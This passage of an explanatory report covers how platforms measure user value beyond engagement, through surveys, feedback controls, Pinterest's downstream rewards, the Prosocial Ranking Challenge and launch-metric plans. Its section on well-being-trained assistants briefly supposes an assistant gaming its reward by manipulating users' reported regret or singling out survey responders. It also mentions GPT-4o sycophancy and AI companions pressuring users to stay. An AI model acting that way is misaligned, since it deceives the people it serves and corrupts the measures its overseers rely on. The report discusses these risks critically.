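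Their alternative learns from past experiments instead of past users. It finds old experiments whose first 20 days resemble those of the new one, looks at how their effects had changed by day 55, and predicts a similar change. It outperformed simplified versions of the surrogate index on the DoorDash data. Hartog and his co-authors couldn't compare it with the full index because they had only daily averages, not records of individual users.

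Few companies have run enough long experiments to use this method. Those that have may have an unrepresentative set, because teams tend to stop a test early when a change is obviously bad. Their records then contain many changes that did well and few that did serious harm, so predictions of harm are likely to be the least reliable.

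## Measuring what users value

Netflix can estimate the result of a two-month test from its first two weeks, but that result still measures only how much people use the service. A company needs other evidence to find out whether that use was worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues wrote their 2024 review of such evidence after a one-day workshop with 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and elsewhere. Outsiders can't check what people from the platforms said anonymously at the workshop, but the review also lists the public evidence for each point.

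### Asking whether something was worth the time

The most direct method is to ask people a short question about a random sample of the items they see. Facebook and Instagram have asked users whether a post was worth their time. Random sampling avoids one weakness of clicks and likes, most of which come from a small share of users.

YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, then asks for the reason if the rating is very low or very high. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars. Since few people fill in the survey, YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items.

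The engineers of the invented evening app could do the same by asking "Was this worth your time?" under 20,000 randomly chosen suggestions, half of them for daily users and half for occasional ones.

| | Daily users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions shown | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers | 2,000 | 500 |
| Answers that were "yes" | 1,600 | 200 |
| Questions shown per answer | 5 | 20 |

They then train a model to predict a "yes" from what they know about the user and the item. Daily users gave four fifths of the answers, so an uncorrected model would mostly fit their tastes. The usual correction is to weight each answer by the number of questions asked per answer received, which is 5 for daily users and 20 for occasional ones. This lowers the overall share of "yes" answers from 72% to 60%. As with Couchsurfing's survey, the result will still be too favourable if disappointed people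 in both groups tend to ignore the question.

Finally, the engineers add the prediction to the ranking score:

score = predicted minutes + w × predicted chance of a "yes"

Suppose the app can suggest a video series with 40 predicted minutes and a 40% chance of a "yes", or a cookery lesson with 25 minutes and an 80% chance. If the app scores each option as its predicted minutes plus w times the chance of a "yes", the lesson ranks first only if w is above 37.5, so someone has to decide whether a "yes" is worth more than 37.5 minutes of viewing. Multiplying the two predictions, much like valued watchtime, avoids that decision and ranks the lesson first, with 20 valued minutes against 16 for the series. But multiplying still treats an hour rated four stars as twice as good as half an hour with the same rating, which may not be true.

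The predictions are rough, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That is poor for guessing one person's opinion of one post, but it can still help a feed choose from a large pool. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions will average about half a standard deviation above the mean in people's actual answers. With perfect predictions, they would average about 2.7 standard deviations above it.

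Wording also affects survey answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales they rarely choose anything below four, which may be why the options in one YouTube survey ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

Companies can also take advantage of this sensitivity. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies demoting content it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey results partly reflected a judgement staff had already made.

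Predicted answers can still change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

How much user surveys change a service depends on the weight the company gives to the answers. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, said in an interview reported by Search Engine Journal that the company tries to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do. According to PPC Land, he also said that no signal has a fixed weight. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. The Mozilla Foundation disputes that YouTube puts satisfaction first and argues that it still puts engagement ahead of well-being. YouTube could be using surveys as it describes and still give them too little weight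 to satisfy Mozilla.

### Buttons, settings and who uses them

Companies use surveys to learn what a sample of users think, and controls to let each user change her own feed. She can block an account, mute a word or tap "see less like this". The platform can apply her choice directly, and can also train a model on everyone's choices to predict which posts a user would reject. It then gives that prediction a negative weight in the ranking score, as X does with the predicted chance that a user will report a post.

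In 2022, Facebook described a test in which a model learned to predict dislikes from light negative feedback, such as taps on the small cross in the corner of a post. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised the survey measure for "worth your time" by 3.3% and the one for "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. Inflammatory viral posts became 8% to 10% less common. The model learned from taps and the improvement appeared in surveys, so two sources of evidence agreed.

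But most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users touch these controls, apart from following accounts. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, shows how much the default matters. Only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure reliably measures what people prefer, since the first would suggest that almost nobody wants likes hidden and the second that a third of people do or don't mind.

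People can also use controls against others. A 2019 study found Twitter users reporting accounts and dismissing posts to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit how much one person's reports can count, or give users trust scores based on their past reports.

### Rating the content itself

A quality rating describes the item, so it is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to judge web pages against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. Platforms usually have people rate a small set of items, train a classifier on those ratings, and add its output to the ranking score as a bonus or penalty.

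This helps when popularity is misleading. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Many workshop participants had found the same conflict between quality and predicted engagement.

The conflict between engagement and quality is hard to measure from the posts people see. Suppose a feed shows a post if it is either very engaging or very good, and engagement and quality are unrelated in the full pool. Any poor post in the feed must then be very engaging, or the feed wouldn't show it. Quality and engagement will therefore look opposed among the posts shown, even though they aren't in the full pool. To measure how they are actually related, a platform also has to examine the posts it rejected.

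Quality ratings also depend on someone's idea of quality. A rater may mark down a crude joke that thousands of people enjoyed, and a rating that is the same for every viewer can't reflect their enjoyment. One way to rely less on raters is to give extra weight to approval from people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used a related method to choose which user-written corrections to display. Bridging could still favour bland posts over a minority's justified complaint.

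### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Staff have to decide how much each kind of evidence should count. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues proposed a way to learn this from data. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and estimate its probability from everything the user did. To connect behaviour to value, they need one action, called the anchor, whose meaning they trust.

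They applied the method to notifications that told Twitter users about a tweet they might like. The anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody who taps it valued the tweet. If so, every tap comes from the group that didn't value it, which gives a simple relation for any behaviour, such as clicking or replying:

chance the tweet had no value = share who tap "See less often" ÷ share who would tap it if nobody valued the tweet

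In this table, the rates of tapping are invented, but they lead to the probabilities that the paper reports.

| What the user did | Share who tapped "See less often" | Share who would tap if nobody valued the tweet | Inferred chance of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 1.4% | 4% | 65% |
| Replied to the tweet | 0.28% | 4% | 93% |

The share in the third column is hard to measure because logs don't record it. People often look at a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it, so clicks and complaints tend to occur together. When Milli and colleagues left this link out of their model, a clicked notification had an estimated 32% chance of being valued, compared with the 50% they assumed for notifications in general, so a click appeared to be a bad sign. Including the link raised the estimate to 65%.

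To estimate the missing share, the researchers compared notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm with others sent at random. They assumed that people valued half of the first group and none of the second, an approach they describe as rough. If the algorithm was already good at attracting clicks, people would click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value, and the method would overstate how strongly clicks indicate value.

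The method also picks up combinations that a weighted sum misses. Spending many minutes on Twitter was strong evidence of value if the person had opened the app from the notification (91%), but it added nothing if they were already in the app when they clicked (64%), since they might have stayed anyway.

The method depends on its anchor, a tap on "See less often." The tap must mean that the tweet had no value, and it must mean this whatever the person did beforehand. Someone who enjoys a friend's tweets but taps the button to stop her phone from buzzing would break the first condition. If people who don't know the button exists tend to linger on tweets, their lack of complaints could make lingering look better than it is. Likes would be a worse anchor, because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or politely end a conversation.

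Milli and colleagues reported no A/B test. They argued that engagement figures can't validate a measure designed to differ from engagement. Instead, they checked whether the results made sense, for instance whether a reply counted for more than a click. They suggest comparing the inferred values with survey answers, which would be a stronger test, but they don't do this in the paper.

### Giving up use now for visits later

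Many companies accept a lower-engagement feed only if it brings people back. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than a chronological feed does. Workshop participants generally believed that adding quality ratings raises retention further. The YouTube and Facebook tests support this view, since an early loss or gain in those tests later reversed.

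They also thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, predict retention better than quick ones, such as writing a short comment or viewing an item. Turning this into exact weights is difficult because testing every combination would take too many long experiments, and past records mix the effect of the feed with differences between the people using it.

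There is less evidence on surveys. The review's abstract says that item surveys can increase retention, and several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with retention. But the authors knew of no clear public evidence.

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images called pins, has published a more recent attempt to rank for later visits. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, first looked for early signs that a user would become more active. They took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and examined what they did on a given day. They then checked who went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, which about 4% did.

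The raw counts were misleading because people who see more pins do more of everything. When the team adjusted for how many pins each person saw and for their usual habits, light browsing across many topics became a bad sign, while saving pins and exploring related ones in depth remained good signs. A model built on these signals could tell a person who would become more active from one who wouldn't about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

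Pinterest turned these findings into "downstream rewards", which give a recommendation credit for what happens later in the visit. The main one is:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ the value of the one after it, and so on. γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the credit for later actions. Suppose a save is worth 1, other actions are worth nothing, and γ is 0.9. If a woman opens a picture of a kitchen, then saves the first and fourth pins she comes to, the kitchen picture gets a credit of 1 + 0.9³, or about 1.73. A click model would give the picture the same credit whether she saved those pins or left at once.

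Another reward penalises pins that people open and abandon almost immediately. A further one favours engagement with pins outside a person's established interests. Pinterest adds predictions of these rewards to its ranking score, or gives the relevant examples extra weight in training. It chooses the weights to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement level.

The tests on the home feed ran for about a month. Pinterest counts a session as successful if the user takes at least one of several actions, such as saving, searching or clicking.

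| What the ranking rewarded or penalised | Successful sessions | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Pins abandoned almost at once (penalty) | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Engagement with new interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

Weekly users rose by 0.1% in the first of these tests. Similar rewards in the ranking of notifications raised them by about 0.11%.

Pinterest first applied the penalty to every pin that a person closed within one second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, and the company would have kept this version if it had looked only at the average. But over a longer period, people who used Pinterest less often became less active. Half a second turned out to be a better threshold for them, and the revised version did well with both frequent and infrequent users.

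These rewards predict later use better than clicks do, but they don't measure benefit to users. Someone who goes from one visit a week to three counts as a success whether she is visiting to plan a kitchen or because she can't sleep. A session also counts as successful if it includes a search, so a fault that makes people search again could raise the total, as one did at Bing. Wang and colleagues found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, but they note that this is only a correlation.

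The best sign of benefit in the results is that people hid and reported fewer pins when the ranking penalised the ones they abandoned. Saves are probably a sign of benefit too, because saving is deliberate, though people may never cook a recipe they save. Pinterest could find out by asking people in both groups, a month later, whether they had made anything they saved. Couchsurfing based its measure on a similar question.

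### Changing feeds to help society

Companies can also ask people about their general well-being, but ranking changes rarely affect the answers much. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on well-being or political polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and those without it.

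Measuring such small effects takes very large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a common rule is:

answers needed in each group = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400 answers in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. If 5% of people respond, the company would have to ask 3.2 million people in each group to detect the smaller effect. Effects on the answers to narrower questions are easier to detect. A change may clearly reduce the number of teenagers who report unwanted messages from strangers without having a detectable effect on teenagers' life satisfaction.

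*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of alternative rankings. It used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, so the study could run without the platforms' cooperation. The 9,386 American participants kept their usual feeds or received one of five alternatives, from around the 2024 presidential election campaign until early 2025.

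Two of the alternatives ranked posts higher if a classifier detected qualities such as compassion or reasoning in them, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. A fourth chose posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

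| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Change compared with usual feeds |
|---|---|
| Hostility between the parties (index) | −0.027 SD |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop is about as large as two and a half years of growth. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

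*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, stresses that reducing polarisation didn't always reduce engagement. The result for X supports this, though the team can't explain why X differed from the other two platforms. But people reported a slightly worse experience, a larger effect than the fall in hostility. The added news and the stereotype-challenging posts accounted for most of this decline. The ranking that moved outrage down the feed reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant loss in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five for a platform to try.

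Given these results, the launch decision would depend on the metric. A company that judged the combined results by time spent would adopt the changes on X and reject them on Facebook. One that relied on reported experience would reject them everywhere, and one that cared most about reducing hostility would adopt them. Better measurement alone can't settle which of these a platform should put first.

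The study may underestimate the effects, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. Publishers also had no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants. On the other hand, the study measured ten main outcomes, and the fall in hostility barely met the usual standard for significance. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out didn't differ measurably between the groups. Some of the researchers are now building similar feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose.

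### Training an assistant for longer-term benefit

A feed can only choose among posts other people wrote, but a company can train its assistant to answer differently. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. This mode would be for advice about relationships, habits and difficult decisions. They would leave the default unchanged for tasks such as coding, where people can judge an answer immediately.

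The user would choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what she asks, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her when it matters. The coach would briefly explain its disagreement in terms of her goals, and she could overrule it or switch roles.

Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who rarely replies. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and a rater would probably approve of it every time. Over several weeks, the same answer could keep the person from facing the likely truth, and scores for individual replies would not show that harm.

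Anderson and colleagues describe three sources for a better reward signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- A grader could check each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view.
- A model could read part of a conversation and predict how it will turn out for the user.
- The company could ask volunteers days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, then train the assistant to prefer conversations that led to less regret.

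The second source helps with the long delay between a reply and its consequences. Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance of a good outcome when a conversation begins, 40% after the assistant's first reply and 65% after its second. The training system can score the replies −0.10 and +0.25. The scores add up to 0.15, the change from beginning to end, so the assistant can't raise its total just by prolonging the conversation. This technique, called potential-based shaping, spreads a late reward over earlier steps but doesn't define a good outcome.

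Measuring well-being requires defining it, and people disagree about how. A man who gives up a secure job to care for his father may become less happy and still think he did the right thing. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one theory of well-being. They suggest that studies use established questionnaires and outcomes specific to each decision. They also want limits on harm to others, which a measure of the user's satisfaction would miss. For example, after talking to an agreeable chatbot like the one Cheng and colleagues tested, a user might report no regret about a quarrel with her sister, even if her sister regrets it very much.

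Privacy is another difficulty, because a company can't learn how a decision turned out without asking about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already shape people's lives through engagement targets that nobody audits. But they also want the assistant to notice patterns such as lost sleep, growing distress or repeated requests for reassurance, which requires tracking the information that many people would least like a company to have.

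Anderson and colleagues defend the mode against the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose it and can leave it. This protects people who don't want advice, but it limits how much good the mode can do. If people adopt it as rarely as they change their feed settings, only a few percent will use it. A person who has become convinced of a delusion is unlikely to ask for a coach, and may overrule one. Making the mode the default would reach more people but remove the consent that justifies it. Anderson and colleagues concede that even the names and layout of the options can steer people.

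One objection to leaving training alone and relying on product features such as break reminders is that those features would constantly work against a model trained to please. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o somewhat supports this objection, since a new system prompt wasn't enough to fix the model's sycophancy.

Anderson and colleagues say less about how an assistant might exploit their new targets. They warn that training on a substitute for well-being can produce appealing behaviour that misses the real goal, but the same applies to their own measures. An assistant rewarded for low regret could learn to talk people out of taking risks, or to persuade them afterwards that things had gone well. One rewarded for inviting other points of view could do so in every reply, even to someone describing abuse. Williams and colleagues' models learned to treat a small group of users differently from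 others, and an assistant that remembers people could likewise learn which of them answer follow-up surveys.

A company could make this harder by keeping some measures out of training. For example, it could train on reported regret, then check whether a separate sample of users had made progress towards goals they had written down beforehand. It would also need a comparison group. Anderson and colleagues report no trial of such a mode, so nobody yet knows whether it would leave people better off or how many would keep using it.

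## What designers can change before and after launch

Nobody has yet tried the assistant mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, but a team can change what it measures without waiting for a new kind of training. Designers and user researchers can influence the choice of success metric before anyone builds a feature. After launch, they can check whether the metric still measures what the team thought it did.

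### Starting from a goal

*Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010), by three Google employees, describes a procedure called Goals, Signals, Metrics. The team first agrees on what the product should help people do. It then lists signals, the actions or feelings that would show the goal had been met or missed. Finally, it turns the signals into numbers it can track over time.

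Teams often start from what their servers already record. Rodden and her co-authors call the usual set PULSE, for page views, uptime, latency (how slowly the service responds), seven-day active users and earnings. These numbers matter but are hard to interpret. Page views may rise because people like a feature or because it confuses them. Weekly users can grow from 1,000 to 1,100 even if all the original 1,000 have left.

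Their alternative is a set of five categories called HEART.

| Category | What it covers | Example at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Attitudes, such as satisfaction | A weekly survey about iGoogle, a personalised home page |
| Engagement | How often or how deeply people use the product | Share of Gmail's weekly users who came on at least five days |
| Adoption | How many people start using it | New users of Google Finance during the 2008 market crash |
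| Retention | How many earlier users are still there later | Whether those new users stayed |
| Task success | Speed, completion and errors | Error rates in Google Maps with one search box instead of two |

A team picks the categories that suit its goal. Engagement, for instance, may mean little for software people have to use at work. Rodden and colleagues advise choosing signals that move only when the experience gets better or worse. They add that failure is sometimes easier to spot than success, because people abandon a task or press "undo".

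HEART's creators had used the method on more than 20 Google products and found it helpful, but they aren't neutral judges. The method also doesn't steer a team away from holding users' attention. Three of its five categories measure use, and the Gmail team valued the metric it chose partly because it predicted retention. A team whose stated goal is "people spend more time with us" can follow every step and end up with minutes of use as its metric.

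### Imagining the metric at its limit

The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), which Google's PAIR research group wrote for people who design AI products, gives more advice on choosing the goal itself. Its chapter *User Needs* advises designers, product managers and engineers to design the reward function together. The guidebook defines this as the formula that defines a right or wrong prediction for the model, which covers what earlier sections called the training objective.

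The chapter's most useful question is what would happen to users, their friends and family, and society "if the reward function were perfectly optimized". For example, it would be good if a search engine always found the best page, but probably not if an app held people's attention all day.

The team also has to weigh two kinds of mistake. The chapter's invented running app, for example, can suggest a run that someone doesn't want or fail to suggest one she would have enjoyed. If the app suggests ten outings and she likes eight, its precision is 80%. If she would have liked twenty of the outings on offer, its recall is 40%. Precision probably matters more for outings than for videos, because a bad outing is worse for the user. But missed outings don't appear in the logs, so a team that looks only at complaints will tend to become too cautious.

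With the chapter's worksheet, *User Needs + Defining Success*, a team considers whether a metric is meaningful for all users, how it might harm some of them, and whether it will still describe success on day 1,000. The team then completes a sentence stating what it will do if the metric passes a set threshold. In the running app example, the team agrees in advance that if people open the app often but complete only 25% of their runs, it will talk to users and reconsider how many notifications it sends. A team that tracked only how often people opened the app would miss the unfinished runs.

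In *Defining Success Upfront*, a talk at Stanford, Julie Zhuo (2016), then Facebook's vice president of product design, gave a practical reason for defining success early. Once results come in, she said, people tend to notice the good news and want to feel their effort was worth it. Her team was building a page to help people find Facebook groups, and it decided beforehand that joining a group wouldn't count by itself, since a giant flashing red button would also make more people join. To count, people had to still be active in the group about three months later. This excludes people who click to join but don't stay active, but it still measures use, so someone who spent those three months quarrelling in the group would count as a success.

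### A metric plan for the evening app

The hypothetical evening app suggests videos or local walks, and its team has so far measured its success by how many minutes people spend in it. They could replace that measure in six steps.

1. **State the change wanted in the user's life.** The team writes that people should spend more of their evenings in ways they are glad of the next day. The sentence mentions neither videos nor the app.
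2. **List what would show success and failure.** Someone might say the evening was well spent, or go back to the walking group without a reminder. She might also stay up later than she meant to, feel unsafe on an outing, or delete the app.
3. **Choose measures.** Each morning the app asks a random sample of users whether the previous evening was well spent, including people who ignored its suggestions. The team compares the answers with those of a group on the old version.
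4. **Push each measure to its extreme.** With minutes, nobody leaves the sofa. With the number of outings, the app sends tired people out every night at their own expense. With "well spent" answers, it could raise its score by driving away everyone who tends to say no.
5. **Pair the success metric with guardrails.** Deleted accounts would reveal people being driven away. Answers from people who use the app after midnight would reveal harm that the overall average hides.
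6. **Write the launch rule before the results arrive.**

For the last step, the team can borrow from Spotify. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe a rule that recommends releasing a change only if it meets four conditions:

- At least one success metric is clearly better.
- Every guardrail metric has stayed within a limit set in advance.
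- No metric is clearly worse.
- The experiment passes checks that it ran properly.

The second condition is stricter than the guardrail in the app's earlier test. Autoplay passed that guardrail because its 100 extra deletions could have been due to chance. Spotify's approach, called a non-inferiority test, requires the team to show that any harm is smaller than an agreed limit. If the limit were 250 extra deletions, autoplay would have failed, because the true figure could have been as high as 300.

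The third condition catches small but definite losses. If a score falls by 0.8 points with a margin of error of 0.5, the drop is within a two-point limit but is almost certainly real.

In the app's plan below, "clearly" means that the whole 95% range is on one side of zero. For each guardrail, the whole range has to be within the limit.

| Role | What the team measures | Condition for launch |
|---|---|---|
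| Success metric | Share of people who say their evening was well spent | Clearly higher |
| Guardrail | The same share among people who use the app after midnight | No more than 2 points lower |
| Guardrail | Accounts deleted per million users in two weeks | No more than 250 extra |
| Guardrail | Revenue per user | No more than 2% lower |
| Warning sign | All the measures above except revenue, plus reports of unsafe outings | None clearly worse |
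| Validity check | Sizes of the two groups and their survey response rates | No difference beyond chance |

Unlike Spotify's rule, the plan leaves revenue out of the "none clearly worse" condition. Otherwise the team could never give up even a little revenue for better evenings. The team still tracks minutes but doesn't use them to decide whether to launch.

Now the team tests two new versions for two weeks, with a million people in each group. One version puts series with cliffhangers at the top. The other suggests more walks, and organisers pay nothing to be included. Each group gives 40,000 survey answers, and the team gets another 10,000 by asking everyone who uses the app after midnight.

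| Change from the old version | Limit | Cliffhangers | More walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per user per day | None | +1.50 | −0.76 |
| Evenings well spent (points) | Above 0 | +0.1 ± 0.7 (fails) | +1.0 ± 0.7 |
| The same, after-midnight users | −2 | −2.6 ± 1.4 (fails) | +0.5 ± 1.4 |
| Deleted accounts per million | +250 | +20 ± 200 | −50 ± 200 |
| Revenue per user | −2% | +5.0% ± 0.4 | −2.5% ± 0.4 (fails) |

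The cliffhangers raise use and revenue by 5% without a clear rise in deletions, so the company would have released them under its old rule. They fail the new rule both because people's evenings are no better on average and because late-night users' evenings are worse.

The walks version also fails, but only on revenue. It sends an extra 20 people out of every 1,000 on a walk each evening. Each of them would otherwise have watched a 40-minute series with a 40% chance of being worthwhile. The walk has a 90% chance, which accounts for the one-point gain. The app also loses 38 minutes of viewing per person, worth 38 cents in ads. If organisers paid 38 cents for everyone who turned up, the app would lose no revenue. About 14 cents would be enough for the walks to pass, because the measured loss would fall to 1.6%, which stays within the 2% limit even with the 0.4-point margin added. The walks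 would also pass if the executives raised the limit to 3%.

### What a written rule can't fix

Every guardrail makes it harder for a good change to pass. The plan has one success metric and three guardrails, and a change has to pass all four tests. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With ten guardrails and no success metric, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time.

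Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable risk of missing a good change among the tests. A 20% risk split four ways leaves 5% each, so each test needs a 95% chance of passing a deserving change. By the standard formula, that takes about two thirds more users. (The full rule needs slightly more, because the other checks can also raise false alarms.)

When a clear gain on any one success metric is enough to call a change an improvement, each added metric raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a useless change has a 23% chance of looking like an improvement. The team therefore has to set a stricter threshold for each metric or choose just one.

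The team also needs a yearly limit on total revenue loss, which it can check against a holdout group, because thirty launches that each cut revenue by 2% would together cut it by 45%.

Designers can use a careful rule to pursue any goal. In the Spotify paper's example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played.

### Watching the product after launch

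A launch test can't include people who left months ago, and a retention figure shows only that they left. Designers can interview them to find out why, and whether anything made leaving difficult. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described chatbots that said they needed the user and made their love conditional on the user's investment. Some users felt pressure to stay or come back, and a company that tracked return visits would count them as satisfied customers.

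*User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024) found that software teams already hear from users through interviews, surveys inside the product, observation, incident reports and user requests. But some teams structured their interviews around acquisition, activation, retention, referral and revenue. Interviewers who ask only about those topics may miss the same things as the metrics. The evening app's researchers would do better to ask a former user to describe her last few evenings with the app and let her decide what was wrong with them.

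User complaints need to reach people who can act on them. In *A Seat at the Table* (2025), Syashi Gupta, a designer at SAP, argues that most AI products treat feedback as a formality. Gupta recommends letting people say what was wrong with a reply, such as inaccuracy or an inappropriate tone, and sending their answers to designers and engineers instead of leaving them on a dashboard. This helps only with problems that users notice, and someone who enjoys being flattered won't report the flattery.

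Heavy users need separate checks, and long sessions may be the wrong thing to look for. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests from participants' reports that how often they turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may be better signs of dependence than session length. Suppose someone goes from two half-hour conversations a day to twelve of five minutes each. Her total stays at an hour, but her sessions are much shorter, so a reminder triggered by long sessions would never reach her. The study also found that existing questionnaires about AI dependence didn't match participants' own sense of whether they were dependent, so a company shouldn't rely on such a questionnaire alone.

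*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) proposes checking whether a companion's attentiveness serves teenagers and other vulnerable users or mainly prolongs the conversation. It also recommends letting people pause, reset or end the relationship without pressure. A team could test for that pressure every month by having staff try to end a relationship with the companion.

Designers also need to check the success metric itself. The evening app could phone 1,000 people one month after they said an evening was well spent and ask whether they still think so. If 80% say yes in January but only 65% in July, the 15-point drop is far larger than the margin of error, and the app may have learned to suggest things that please people only until the next morning.

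Finally, the team needs to decide how it will respond to bad news and who can act without calling a meeting. The worksheet's template works well for this.

| If this happens | The team will |
|---|---|
| Someone reports feeling unsafe on an outing | Stop suggesting that organiser the same day |
| Late-night users' answers fall 2 points below their level at launch and stay there for a month | Halve the weight of predicted minutes for those users and interview 20 of them |
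| Fewer than 70% still call the evening well spent a month later | Pause launches that rely on the next-day answer |
| A holdout shows that the year's launches have made evenings worse | Roll back the most likely causes, one at a time |

The second row includes a month's wait because satisfaction can fall after a redesign and then recover. This happened when Google redesigned iGoogle, and Rodden and colleagues attributed it to people's dislike of change. A team that reversed every launch after a bad week would have dropped a design that users came to like. But a team can't wait a month when someone's safety is at risk.

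### Who decides inside a company

A designer can write such a plan in an afternoon but usually can't make anyone follow it. The best evidence on this comes from "responsible AI" or AI ethics staff, who, like designers, advise on products that other people own.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who work on AI ethics in industry. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem doesn't threaten a launch. One, at a company with established guidelines and review procedures, described the instructions before a major release: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Another had managed to add a fairness metric to the company's A/B testing system, but said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action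 on it is another".

Product managers usually made the final decision, within deadlines set by executives. Several ethics staff thought this was right, since a product also has to be useful and affordable. When one ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive uses of a new generative AI product, the product team kept the feature because it was exciting to sell, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

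Employees' career incentives reinforce the metrics. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) drew on 25 interviews, mostly with ethics workers at technology companies. They found that companies tended to judge people by their contribution to a "North Star" metric, the single number a company puts above the rest, so promotions depended on improving it and meeting launch deadlines. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, said that even when people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". He had once heard that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics would change everything.

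Chris Novak, a former head of research and design at Xbox, likewise argues in *How to stop ‘death-by-measurement’ from killing your product’s vision* (2025) that people will deliver whatever measure affects their performance reviews. He gives the example of a shop team and a subscription team working on the same product. Each subscription may mean one less sale for the shop, so the teams push for conflicting changes to the page. These accounts describe reviews and promotions rather than pay, so they can't show how much of anyone's bonus depended on engagement.

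Companies also ask for stronger evidence when a change would reduce use. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had to show that his company, which was built around engagement, would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence. The evening app's team released autoplay after seeing only nine extra seconds of use a day.

### Arguments that persuade managers

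Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that worked, of which regulation was the strongest. One interviewee said that a lawyer who calls something a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Because of Meta's settlement with the states, its staff can make the same kind of argument about teenagers' use at night.

The second argument is product quality. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Kate offers to help engineers build a better product, because "everyone can get behind making better products". She very rarely says "ethics" or "fairness" to them. The third argument works during a crisis, when a scandal or an election makes managers willing to accept changes they would normally resist. One engineer's emergency fix for sensitive content led to a broader, lasting project.

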